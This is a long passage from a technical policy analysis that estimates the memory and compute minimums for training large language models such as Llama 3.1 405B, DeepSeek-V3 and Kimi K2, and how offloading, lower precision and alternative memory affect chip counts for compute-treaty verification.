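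The largest open models have grown faster than HBM per accelerator. Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest in 2024. Two years later, Moonshot announced K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026), almost seven times as many. HBM per accelerator grew only 3.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin. The minimum therefore rose from 102 H100s for Llama to 195 Rubins for K3. Even with AMD's 432 GB accelerator, K3 would need 130 chips.

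The comparison is less clear at the frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their models. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, and Xu and colleagues advise treating them as rough orders of magnitude. If the highest estimate is right, GPT-4 needed at least 450 accelerators with 80 GB each, more than twice as many as K3 needs with 288 GB each. The minimum for closed models may well have fallen since GPT-4, depending on how much the models have grown.

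The number of packages needed to hold K3's training state has dropped sharply since 2020, but the computing power that comes with the necessary memory has not. With the 40 GB A100 of 2020, that computing power equals about 440 H100s. The figure is 700 with H100s themselves, 398 with H200s, and about 790 with the 195 Rubins that could hold the same state.

All of these figures are far below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the level below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect undeclared sites to become much harder to detect. This was true even before HBM capacity grew, so if memory were the only constraint, a developer could have hidden a frontier training run using 2020 accelerators.

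### Why every expert takes up memory

Four of the five models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, and their memory minimums are large relative to the arithmetic they do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would do about as much arithmetic per token as K3, but its training state would fit on 26 H100s, while K3's needs 700.

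Hardly any experts are idle during training, so a developer can't save much high-bandwidth memory by moving idle ones to cheaper memory. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on batches of 67 million tokens, and the router in each layer sent every token to 8 of 384 experts. If the load is even, each expert handles about 1.4 million tokens per batch. Every expert therefore uses its parameters, receives gradients and gets an update in every step, and all of its 16 bytes per parameter are in use. Developers can move some of the state to server memory between uses, but this requires extra data transfers for experts and dense layers alike.

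Developers accept the extra memory because it saves computation. In small-scale experiments, Moonshot added more experts while keeping the number of parameters used per token fixed. To reach the same accuracy as a model that used one expert in 48, a model that used one in 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation, and a model that used one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. K3 uses an even smaller share, 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56.

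The minimum memory therefore depends partly on how the developer designs the model. A developer with little HBM but plenty of computing power could train a model with fewer experts, though Moonshot's figures suggest this would take up to about 70% more arithmetic for the same result. An inspector therefore couldn't conclude that a cluster was unsuitable for training a capable model just because it had little memory.

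### Why developers use more than the minimum

| Model | Accelerator | Memory minimum | One working copy of the model | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 102 | 128 | more than 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 (80 GB) | 168 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Kimi K2 | H800 (80 GB) | 260 | 256 | – |
| A.X K1 | H200 | 74 | – | 1,024 |
| A.X K2 | B200 | 77 | – | 512 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A.X K1 and A.X K2 are Korean mixture-of-experts models with 519 billion and 688 billion parameters. The figures for their training runs come from their developers' plans.

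Meta used 128 accelerators per copy of Llama 3.1 405B because it divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive groups and split the arithmetic within each group eight ways. Accelerators that share the arithmetic of one layer exchange results several times per layer, so they need the fastest links available, and an H100 server connects eight accelerators with such links. Developers also prefer regular group sizes that suit the structure of the model, and 128 is the smallest power of two above 102. The additional accelerators also provide useful memory, since the full training state would take about 51 GB on each of 128 H100s, leaving 29 GB for activations and everything else.

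Dividing layers into consecutive groups requires extra memory. The accelerators with the first layers would sit idle while a batch travelled to the last layers and back, so developers cut each batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. The first group then has to store activations for several pieces at once. For V3, DeepSeek used a schedule that reduces idle time but keeps two copies of the parameters and gradients. Moonshot rejected it for K2 because it would take too much memory at a trillion parameters. The Shenzhen engineers rejected a related schedule because their devices had only about 10 GB to spare.

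Kimi K2 is an exception in the table because its working copy used slightly fewer accelerators than the minimum. The formula assumes that one copy's accelerators hold the entire training state. Moonshot kept the parameters and gradients on the copy's 256 accelerators, but spread the optimizer's values over the whole cluster or, on the smallest clusters, moved some of them into server memory. The training state took up about 30 GB of each accelerator's 80 GB. The other 50 GB couldn't hold all the activations, so Moonshot recalculated some, stored others as 8-bit numbers and sent the rest to server memory.

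A layout that only just fits can also be slow. With 64 GB per device, the Shenzhen engineers initially had to split the arithmetic in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro four ways. Communication between devices took 52% of the measured processing time, and utilisation was under 12%. They later found a layout that split the attention layers only two ways. This layout and faster software for the individual calculations together raised utilisation to 34%.

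For the two Korean models, memory had little to do with the number of accelerators. The developers worked out how much computation their available hardware and time allowed, then designed each model to fit. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit of about 75 days on 1,024 H200s, nearly 14 times the memory minimum, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit of about 70 days on 512 B200s. A.X K2 is a third larger than A.X K1, but it was planned for half as many accelerators, with about a third less HBM in total. The developers could halve the number because the B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as the H200.

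## The far larger number needed to finish in time

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 400 trillion a second, so one would take about 3,000 years. The 102 H100s that can hold the training state would take 30 years, so in practice the number of accelerators a developer needs for a model like this depends on the time available.

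### The compute minimum

The compute minimum is the total arithmetic in a run divided by the amount one accelerator can do in the time allowed. Xu and colleagues calculate it with a formula equivalent to

N<sub>comp</sub> = C ÷ (U × F × T), rounded up,

where C is the run's total FLOP, U the utilisation, F the accelerator's peak FLOP/s and T the time in seconds. A developer has to satisfy both limits, so the larger of the memory minimum and the compute minimum decides the number of accelerators.

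The usual estimate of C is 6 × A × D, where A is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it calculates gradients for both the intermediate results and the parameters, so the total is about six. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for each token, so C is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Meta reports 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

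Assuming 40% utilisation and a 60-day run, Xu and colleagues calculate that training would need 18,478 H100s or 8,125 B200s, each about 180 times the memory minimum. They compare the H100 figure with the 16,000 or more H100s that Meta reported using, and describe this as a check of scale rather than a reconstruction of the run. The check is fairly weak because they chose the 60-day length, and a different length would have given a different number.

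### Why the memory minimum would take 30 years

The run would also take about 30 years on the 45 B200s that can hold Llama's training state, even though a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100.

An H100 has 64 GB of usable memory, enough for the training state of 4 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Its share of the work is therefore 6 × 4 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, which takes 30 years at 40% of peak speed. A B200 holds 2.25 times as many parameters and so has 2.25 times as much work to do, but it is also about 2.28 times as fast, so it takes almost as long.

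Combining the formulas for the two minimums gives the time a run takes on the memory minimum, leaving out activations and rounding:

T<sub>mem</sub> = 6η ÷ (b × U) × D × (H ÷ F) × (A ÷ P)

The symbols η, b, H and P mean the same as in the formula for the memory minimum. With the values used so far (80% usable memory, 16 bytes per parameter and 40% utilisation), the first term is 0.75.

Every parameter in a dense model is active, so the last term is 1 and the time depends only on the number of tokens and on H ÷ F, the ratio of an accelerator's memory to its speed. A dense model twice as large needs twice as much arithmetic but also twice as many chips to hold it, so training it on the same number of tokens takes the same time. H ÷ F is 80 GB per H100-equivalent for the H100 and 79 GB for the B200.

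| Accelerator | GB per H100-equivalent | Chips to hold Llama 3.1 405B | Chips to train it in 60 days | Years on the memory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 37 | 236 | 19,915 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 71 | 29 | about 4,570 | 26 |
| Nvidia B200 | 79 | 45 | 8,125 | 30 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 102 | 18,478 | 30 |
| AMD MI355X | 114 | 29 | 7,265 | 41 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 58 | 18,478 | 52 |
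| AMD MI300X | 145 | 43 | 13,983 | 53 |

The chip counts come from Xu and colleagues, except for Rubin, where the same assumptions are applied to Nvidia's specifications.

The H200 shows the effect of memory alone, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 76% more HBM. The extra memory reduces the number of chips needed to hold the model from 102 to 58 but does not change the number needed to finish in 60 days. Training on only 58 H200s would take 52 years, longer than on 102 H100s, because fewer chips share the same work. The TPU v6e has 34 GB of HBM, less than half as much as the H100, yet a developer would need only 8% more TPU v6es than H100s to finish in 60 days.

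### Mixture-of-experts models

The gap is much smaller for mixture-of-experts models, where A ÷ P, the active share of the parameters, is usually a few per cent.

The training state of a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, fits on 250 H100s. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirteenth of Llama's total. About 1,450 H100s could finish in 60 days, which is about six times the memory minimum, compared with 180 times for Llama. The 250 H100s alone would take a little under a year.

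These figures are rounded from those for Kimi K2. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1.04 trillion parameters with 32.6 billion active, which raises the two minimums to 260 and about 1,480. Moonshot designed its training software to run on any multiple of 32 servers with eight H800s each, so the smallest cluster it allowed for had 256 accelerators, which together held a single working copy. By this estimate, training K2 on that cluster would have taken about 11 months.

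| Model | Active share of parameters | Tokens (trillion) | H100s to hold it | H100s to train it in 60 days | Time on the memory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 15.6 | 102 | 18,478 | 30 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.5% | 14.8 | 168 | about 1,600 | 19 months |
| A.X K2 | 4.8% | 8.2 | 172 | about 790 | 9 months |
| Kimi K2 | 3.1% | 15.5 | 260 | about 1,480 | 11 months |
| A model the size of Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 15.5 (assumed) | 700 | about 4,720 | 13 months |

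K3's figure of 104 billion active parameters comes from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which derives it from the model's released configuration. The row uses K2's token count, so the last two figures would rise in proportion if Moonshot trained K3 on more tokens.

All four mixture-of-experts runs would exceed the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Fewer than 5,000 H100s could finish any of them in 60 days, well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. Llama's run would need more than 10,000, because at 40% utilisation that many H100s do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 60 days, a little over half of what Llama needed. The difference is mainly that the mixture-of-experts models need so little arithmetic per token. More HBM on each accelerator wouldn't change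 the 60-day figures. Closed frontier models may take far more arithmetic than any of these open ones.

### Checking the estimates against real runs

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test the method without assuming how long the run took. The test uses GPU-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours they ran. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 matches the H100's speed at this kind of arithmetic. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.31 million GPU-hours, 13% too low.

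*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives figures that explain the gap. It puts the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token, while six times the active parameters is only 222 billion. Most of the difference is probably attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes extra arithmetic that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The paper also reports a measured utilisation of 38.9%, slightly below the assumed 40%. With these two corrections the estimate becomes 2.67 million GPU-hours, within 1% of the reported total.

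The match is close partly because the utilisation figure comes from the speed at which this same cluster trained V3. At the measured 272.8 billion tokens a day, the cluster would process 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days, which accounts for all of the reported GPU-hours. DeepSeek's total therefore probably leaves out time lost to breakdowns.

The 40% also assumes that utilisation is measured against the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and NVIDIA lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was just under 20%. Anyone who put an 8-bit speed into the formula and kept the 40% would underestimate the number of chips by about half.

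For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 26.6 million GPU-hours, which is 14% below the actual figure of 30.84 million, according to the programmer Simon Willison (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The actual figure would keep 16,384 H100s busy for 78 days, not 60. Part of the shortfall arises because the formula omits attention, which adds less than 1% to Llama's arithmetic by Zhao and colleagues' count for sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 9% by NVIDIA's count for sequences twice as long. The formula also omits stoppages, which took up to a tenth of Meta's training time. If the reported hours include stoppages, the two omissions are enough to explain the difference.

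The formula is less accurate for A.X K2, which the Korean company SK Telecom planned around a training budget of 70 days on 512 B200s. For the 8.2 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, the formula gives about 300 B200s. If the run used its full allotment, utilisation was only about 23%. The company may have left a margin for delays. It also accepted some slowdown for stability, with one addition to the model reducing training speed by about 5%, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

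Forty per cent is therefore a figure for skilled teams with well-tuned software. The Shenzhen engineers, working with Huawei accelerators, got no higher than 34%. At 20%, every compute minimum above would double, but the memory minimums would stay the same. A state training a model in secret, with fewer engineers or unfamiliar hardware, might need considerably more chips than estimated here.

SK Telecom's plan also shows that a developer short of computing power can train on less data. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data but only enough computing power to train on half that many, so it selected the text it expected the model to learn the most from.

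### When memory reduces the number of chips, and when speed does

More HBM per accelerator directly lowers the number of chips only when the memory minimum exceeds the number needed to finish in time, which happens when the developer can wait longer than the run would take on the memory minimum. For a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means waiting for decades, so in practice the number of chips depends on arithmetic speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take 18,478 H100s or about 4,570 Rubin accelerators. This fourfold drop matches the increase in 16-bit speed, and it would be the same if Rubin had kept the H100's 80 GB.

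Speed tests on actual hardware show a similar effect. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that each H100 sustained 368 trillion operations a second while training DeepSeek-V3, and each accelerator in a Blackwell rack sustained more than 1,048 trillion. A developer would need about a third as many Blackwells as H100s to finish in the same time. The tests sent equal numbers of tokens to every expert, so both chips would probably be somewhat slower in a real run.

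If a developer is willing to train a mixture-of-experts model slowly, memory can determine the minimum number of chips. About 120 H100s could have done the arithmetic for Kimi K2 in two years, but Moonshot would still have needed 260 to hold the training state. H200s have more memory, so 148 would have been enough. They do arithmetic no faster than H100s, however, so training would have taken about 20 months on the 148 H200s, compared with 11 months on the 260 H100s.

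Faster arithmetic can also bring the number of chips needed to finish in time closer to the minimum set by memory. At 16-bit speed, training Kimi K2 in 60 days would take about 370 Rubins, five times the 73 that can hold it. But Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. If a developer achieved a fifth of the 8-bit peak, as DeepSeek did, about 170 Rubins would be enough, and 73 would finish in under five months. If arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory capacity, memory could determine the minimum number of chips for models like K2 even in runs of ordinary length.

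If inspectors count computing power instead of packages, faster accelerators do not change the amount needed. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100-equivalents on any accelerator with the same utilisation.

### What the estimates leave out

The formula assumes that doubling the number of accelerators doubles the speed. In practice, as the number grows, each one spends more time exchanging data and waiting for the others. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 H100s to 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the number of tokens in each batch fixed, so each copy of the model had half as much work per batch to keep its accelerators busy. Utilisation fell further, to 38%, when Meta trained on very long sequences.

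Losses of this size are modest compared with the gap between the two minimums. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, trained a 220-billion-parameter model on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel accelerators. When they used 32 times as many processors, they got about 90% of the ideal speedup.

Slow links can be a bigger problem. To comply with export rules, Nvidia gave the H800 less than half the H100's link speed within a server. DeepSeek adapted V3 by grouping its experts by server and letting each token use experts in at most four of the eight groups. It also set aside part of each H800's processor to manage the traffic. Even so, the accelerators sat idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step because of how DeepSeek divided the layers among them.

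Failures also slow training, since one faulty accelerator can force an entire run to restart. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and HBM errors another 72. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all of the restarts. At the same failure rate per accelerator, training Kimi K2 would be interrupted about 40 times, whether on 1,480 H100s for 60 days or on 260 for 11 months. The smaller cluster would run for about eight days between interruptions, so failures are unlikely to rule out a long run on few chips.

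Experiments before the main run also take computing power. DeepSeek's GPU-hours exclude the research behind V3's design, which included trials of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Some of this work is easy to do on a small scale. Meta chose Llama's size by training small models with at most 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, less than 0.03% of the main run. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow outside a monitored site, could train one of these models in under three weeks. A developer who copied a published design could skip many of these experiments.

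Reinforcement learning is the omission most closely tied to HBM. In this later stage, a model writes many answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The factor of six doesn't cover writing these answers. The model writes each one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read parameters and stored results from HBM while doing relatively little arithmetic with them. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating answers a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning and identify memory bandwidth as the main limit on that speed. An accelerator with faster memory could therefore reduce the number of chips needed for this stage, even if its arithmetic were no faster.

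DeepSeek used only about 5,000 GPU-hours, roughly 0.2% of the total, for V3's post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. But V3 wasn't a reasoning model, one trained to work through problems at length before answering. Post-training's share is probably much higher for reasoning models, and a compute minimum based only on the main training stage would then be too low.

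## Training with less HBM

Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 102 H100s if its training state takes 16 bytes per parameter and stays entirely in HBM. Developers can lower this minimum to about 64 H100s by using smaller number formats, or nearly eliminate it by keeping the whole state in ordinary server memory. The main drawback is longer training time, which rose by roughly 10% to 60% in recent tests of training from server memory.

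The table applies the formula from Xu and colleagues to each technique, again with 80% of the HBM usable and no activations.

| Change to conventional training | Bytes per parameter in HBM | H100s | B200s | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra 32-bit copy of the gradients | 20 | 127 | 57 | More memory |
| None | 16 | 102 | 45 | – |
| 8-bit parameters | 15 | 95 | 43 | Some precision |
| 4-bit parameters | 14.5 | 92 | 41 | More precision |
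| Two 16-bit running averages, or one 32-bit one | 12 | 76 | 34 | Little known cost |
| Two 8-bit running averages | 10 | 64 | 29 | Some precision |
| Master copy and running averages in server memory | 4 | 26 | 12 | Transfers once per step |
| Whole state in server memory | close to 0 | 1 | 1 | Constant transfers, about 5 TB of server memory |

The first row follows *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), which adds up the gradients at 32-bit precision. The paper estimates that GPT-4, if it has the unconfirmed 1.8 trillion parameters, would need about 461 80 GB A100s just to hold its training state. It puts the real run at about 25,000 A100s, 54 times as many.

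### Recomputing activations

Recomputation isn't in the table because it reduces the memory needed for activations, not for the training state. With full recomputation, the only activations the accelerator keeps are the inputs to each layer.

Xu and colleagues calculate that the input to one layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes 268 MB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. Saving the inputs to all 126 layers takes about 34 GB. The other intermediate results would take more than ten times as much, so without recomputation one sequence would need several hundred gigabytes. The earlier estimate of about 400 H100s, with a sequence on each, assumes that the developer recomputes most activations, because otherwise a sequence wouldn't fit on one H100 and several accelerators would have to share it.

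Tithi and colleagues estimate that full recomputation adds 30% to the total time. This is close to the increase in operations, since the forward pass takes two of the six operations per parameter and running it twice raises the total to eight, a third more. If a run achieved 40% utilisation without recomputation, recomputation would raise the number of H100s needed to train Llama in 60 days from 18,478 to about 24,000.

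Developers can often keep the overhead below the full 30%, for instance by recomputing only the attention calculations or by moving some activations to server memory and fetching them back.

### Smaller numbers

Low-precision formats save much less memory in training than in inference (running a finished model). One 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 62 GB on an H100 with 16-bit parameters, 34 GB with 8-bit parameters and 18 GB with 4-bit parameters (*What Broke & Why* (2026)). In training, the 16-bit parameters account for only 2 of the 16 bytes of memory needed per parameter. Storing them in 8 bits lowers Llama's minimum from 102 H100s to 95, and 4 bits lowers it to 92. Developers use these formats mainly because the arithmetic is faster.

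The optimizer offers more room to save memory, because its master copy and running averages take 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. The K3 checkpoint that Applied Compute saved had 16-bit averages. DeepSeek also used 16-bit averages to train V3, although it kept the gradients at 32 bits. Moonshot's Muon optimizer needs only one average. Either change reduces the training state to 12 bytes per parameter and Llama's minimum to 76 H100s. Developers have already trained models of 671 billion parameters or more with these methods, so a country short of HBM could adopt them at little risk. Engineers have trained smaller models with 8-bit averages, which would reduce Llama's minimum to 64 H100s.

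Fine-tuning can use far less memory if the developer freezes the original parameters, which then need no gradients, master copy or running averages. A common method, LoRA, trains small extra matrices alongside the frozen model. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model of 27 billion parameters with 8,192 tokens used about 70 GB with frozen 16-bit parameters and 38 GB with 4-bit ones, at nearly the same speed. The model's full training state would take 432 GB.

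Four H100s could hold a frozen Llama 3.1 405B at the 4-bit size given in *What Broke & Why*. Adapting a model that somebody else has trained therefore takes few chips, but this technique doesn't help a developer train a new one from scratch.

### Moving the state to server memory

Offloading keeps part of the training state outside HBM. The optimizer's values are the natural ones to offload first, because the accelerators need them only once per step. Updating a parameter takes few operations but a lot of reading and writing, so the server's CPU can do the update instead of sending the values to the accelerators and back. HBM then holds only the 16-bit parameters and gradients, and 26 H100s are enough for Llama.

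Developers can move the parameters out of HBM too, but this made training slow with older software. In *Horizon-LM*, which presents their own faster system, Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026) tested a widely used program called ZeRO-3 Offload on one A100. It sustained 36 trillion operations a second (12% of the chip's peak) with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion (3%) with a 14-billion-parameter one. At 32 billion parameters, it ran out of memory.

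### How Horizon-LM works

Horizon-LM, published in February 2026, keeps the model permanently in server memory and uses HBM as temporary workspace. One training step works as follows.

1. Server memory holds the 16-bit parameters, the 16-bit gradients and Adam's two 32-bit running averages, with all the values for a layer in one block.
2. In the forward pass, the system copies the next layer's parameters into one of two buffers in HBM while the accelerator works on the layer in the other. The accelerator discards each layer after using it and saves activations only at every few layers.
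3. In the backward pass, the accelerator takes a few layers at a time, starting from the end of the model. It fetches their parameters again and recomputes their activations from the nearest saved point.
4. It then goes through those layers in reverse, calculates the gradients for each one and sends them straight to server memory.
5. The conventional processor updates each layer's parameters there while the accelerator carries on with earlier layers.

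The amount of HBM needed therefore depends on the largest layer and the activations, not on the number of layers. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding layers of the same size. Going from 28 layers to 180 increased the model from 7.6 billion to 43 billion parameters, but the memory allocated on the accelerator stayed at 3.83 GB, and speed fell by 20%. In a separate test, making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to about 54 GB.

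Those tests suggest that Llama's layers would fit on a single H100. A test layer with a width of 16,128 needed 44 GB, and Llama's layers are slightly wider, at 16,384, but have a smaller inner part. Training Llama on one H100 would still take about 3,000 years.

Server memory, rather than HBM, then limits model size. Horizon-LM needs 12 bytes of server memory per parameter, so Llama would need 4.9 TB, or three servers with 2 TB each. Nvidia's GB300 rack would help less than ordinary servers because it has slightly less server memory than HBM. Measured memory use was 418 GB for 43 billion parameters, which is less than the 12-byte formula predicts. Either the software saves memory in a way the formula leaves out, or the measurement missed part of the training state.

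Horizon-LM reaches 12 bytes per parameter by dropping the 32-bit master copy that protects small updates from rounding. After fine-tuning on a set of maths problems, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters were as accurate as those trained with other software. This suggests that dropping the copy is safe for short fine-tuning runs, but it is weak evidence about a run of 15 trillion tokens, where rounding errors have much longer to accumulate.

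### Later systems and their speed

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents much the same design as Horizon-LM and adds tests on workstation and gaming cards. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several accelerators in one server. It keeps the 32-bit master copy and makes 16-bit copies from it as the accelerators need them, so it avoids the rounding problem and still stores about 12 bytes per parameter.

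| System | Accelerators | Largest existing model with a reported speed (billion parameters) | Trillion operations a second per accelerator | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-LM | One GH200, 96 GB HBM | 32 | over 250 | at least 25% |
| Horizon-LM | One A100, 80 GB HBM | 32 | 114 | 37% |
| MegaTrain | One RTX A6000, 48 GB GDDR6 | 14 | 57 | 37% |
| MegaTrain | One RTX 3090, 24 GB GDDR6X | 14 | 30 | 21% |
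| SlideDP | Four H100s, 80 GB HBM each | 72 | 450–500 | 46–51% |
| SlideDP | Four RTX 4090s, 24 GB each | 72 | 60 | – |

The GH200 combines an H100 with a conventional processor in one module. Horizon-LM trained models of 72 and 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 TB of server memory. The 120-billion-parameter model would normally need 18 H200s by the 16-byte rule.

SlideDP has the strongest results. Training models of 4 to 72 billion parameters on four H100s, it ran at 85% to 92% of the speed that Yang and colleagues project for the arithmetic alone. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, its speed was within 1% of that of software that keeps everything in HBM. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 11% faster than such software, because moving the state out of HBM made room for batches eight times as large.

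The design depends on large batches, because each layer has to arrive before the accelerator finishes the previous one. In the forward pass, a 16-bit parameter takes 2 bytes of transfer and does 2 operations for every token. The transfers stay hidden if

tokens per accelerator in each step ≥ S ÷ B,

where S is the accelerator's actual speed in FLOP/s and B is the speed of its link to server memory in bytes per second. At 400 trillion FLOP/s and 26 GB/s, a realistic speed for the link in Horizon-LM's ordinary servers, the threshold is about 15,000 tokens for a dense model of any size.

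Mixture-of-experts models are harder to stream because each token uses only a few per cent of the parameters. For Kimi K2, the threshold rises about 32-fold, to 490,000 tokens per accelerator. The largest step that Yang and colleagues describe for SlideDP had about 262,000 tokens per H100. Accelerators in a server can reduce the burden by each fetching part of a layer and exchanging the parts over faster links, but they still compete for the same server memory. On one server in the SlideDP tests, an accelerator copying alone received 15.6 GB/s, while two copying at once received 8.7 GB/s each.

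Streaming also suits small clusters better than large ones. A batch of 16 million tokens gives each of about 1,000 accelerators enough work to stay busy during the transfers. With 18,000 accelerators, each would get fewer than 900 tokens and spend most of its time waiting for data. But a cluster that large hardly needs to stream, since its combined HBM is many times what the training state requires.

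### Accelerators with other kinds of memory

A developer could also try to replace HBM with its nearest alternative, GDDR, the memory on graphics cards. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7. According to *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, and the chip would not need the advanced packaging that HBM requires. Sixty-four of these chips would have enough memory to hold Llama's training state, but Nvidia designed CPX for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. The chip's memory bandwidth would have been 2 TB/s, about a tenth of Rubin's, and it lacked Nvidia's fast links between accelerators.

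The GDDR7 version of CPX never reached the market. In March 2026, Nvidia's Ian Buck told reporters that the company had "pulled" CPX to focus on another inference product, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). Schilling later reported in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that CPX would arrive in early 2027 with HBM4 instead of GDDR7.

The largest training runs on GDDR in these tests used graphics cards. SlideDP fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s with 96 GB of memory in total. The model's training state would conventionally take 1.15 TB. The cards ran at about half the speed they reached with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

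LPDDR, the low-power memory developed for phones, works better as a supplement to HBM. Yuan and colleagues list it at $6–8 per gigabyte, compared with $5–12 for ordinary server memory and about $20 for HBM. The GH200 module has 480 GB of LPDDR with a bandwidth of up to 512 GB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for its HBM. Its accelerator reaches the LPDDR over a link about seven times as fast as the usual connection to server memory. At 400 GB/s, the number of tokens needed to hide transfers behind computation falls from about 15,000 to 1,000. LPDDR has already helped to train models of up to 43 billion parameters, but on hardware that also had HBM beside the logic die.

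Some designs replace HBM with SRAM, very fast memory built into the logic die. SRAM takes up so much space that each chip holds very little. The Groq 3, which Nvidia sells in racks as an inference accelerator alongside Rubin (NVIDIA, 2026), has only 500 MB. Llama's training state would fill about 13,000 of these chips, or 51 full racks. Buck said that even inference with a trillion-parameter model would cost too much on Groq chips alone, so Nvidia pairs them with Rubins that hold the rest of the working data in HBM.

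Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM that can move petabytes per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 44 GB per wafer, Llama's training state would fill almost 150 wafers. Unlike Groq, Cerebras has used its chips for training. In 2023 it trained a family of open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 16 wafers, keeping the parameters in separate memory units and streaming them to the wafers, much as Horizon-LM does. This shows that training without HBM is possible, though the largest of these models was only about a thirtieth of Llama's size.

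Memory makers are also working on high-bandwidth flash, a stacked form of the memory in solid-state drives. *FLINT* (2026) explores it as a way to hold very large models near the accelerator for inference. Flash is poorly suited to training because training rewrites every parameter at each step, and flash wears out with repeated writes.

### How much a shortage would slow training

On a normal schedule, a shortage of HBM would slow the training of a dense model but not prevent it. If the 18,478 H100s that could train Llama in 60 days divided the training state evenly, each would hold only 0.35 GB of it. They would need the rest of their memory mainly for activations and the layers in use. Recomputing activations instead of storing them can reduce the memory needed, but training takes up to 30% longer.

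Moderate cuts in HBM per accelerator would be even easier to compensate for. Wang reports a change to 8-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra. The same change in the current Rubin would raise the minimum for training Llama from 29 accelerators to 43, or to 32 with a 12-byte training state.

A developer with only a few accelerators would have to keep more of the training state in server memory. Going by SlideDP's results, that adds about 9% to 18% to the time the arithmetic takes. Horizon-LM on the GH200 takes roughly 40% to 60% longer than an H100 at 40% utilisation. With the older ZeRO-3 software on an A100, training would take three to twelve times as long, so the slowdown depends heavily on the quality of the software.

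Offloading could matter most to someone training a mixture-of-experts model slowly and in secret. If SlideDP's efficiency carried over, a two-year run of Kimi K2 would need 130 to 145 H100s, instead of the 260 needed to hold its state in HBM. That estimate is optimistic, given how many tokens K2 would need in each step. SlideDP's published tests cover fine-tuning on a single server, and the largest model in these tests had 120 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K2.

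A state with no HBM at all would face a much larger penalty. At the speeds SlideDP reached on RTX 4090s, training Llama in 60 days would take about 62,000 to 122,000 cards, compared with 18,478 H100s. Slow links between servers would probably raise that number. An inspector who tracked only HBM could miss the purchase of those cards, but the site would be considerably larger and easier to find than one built with H100s.

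## How memory capacity and bandwidth affect training speed

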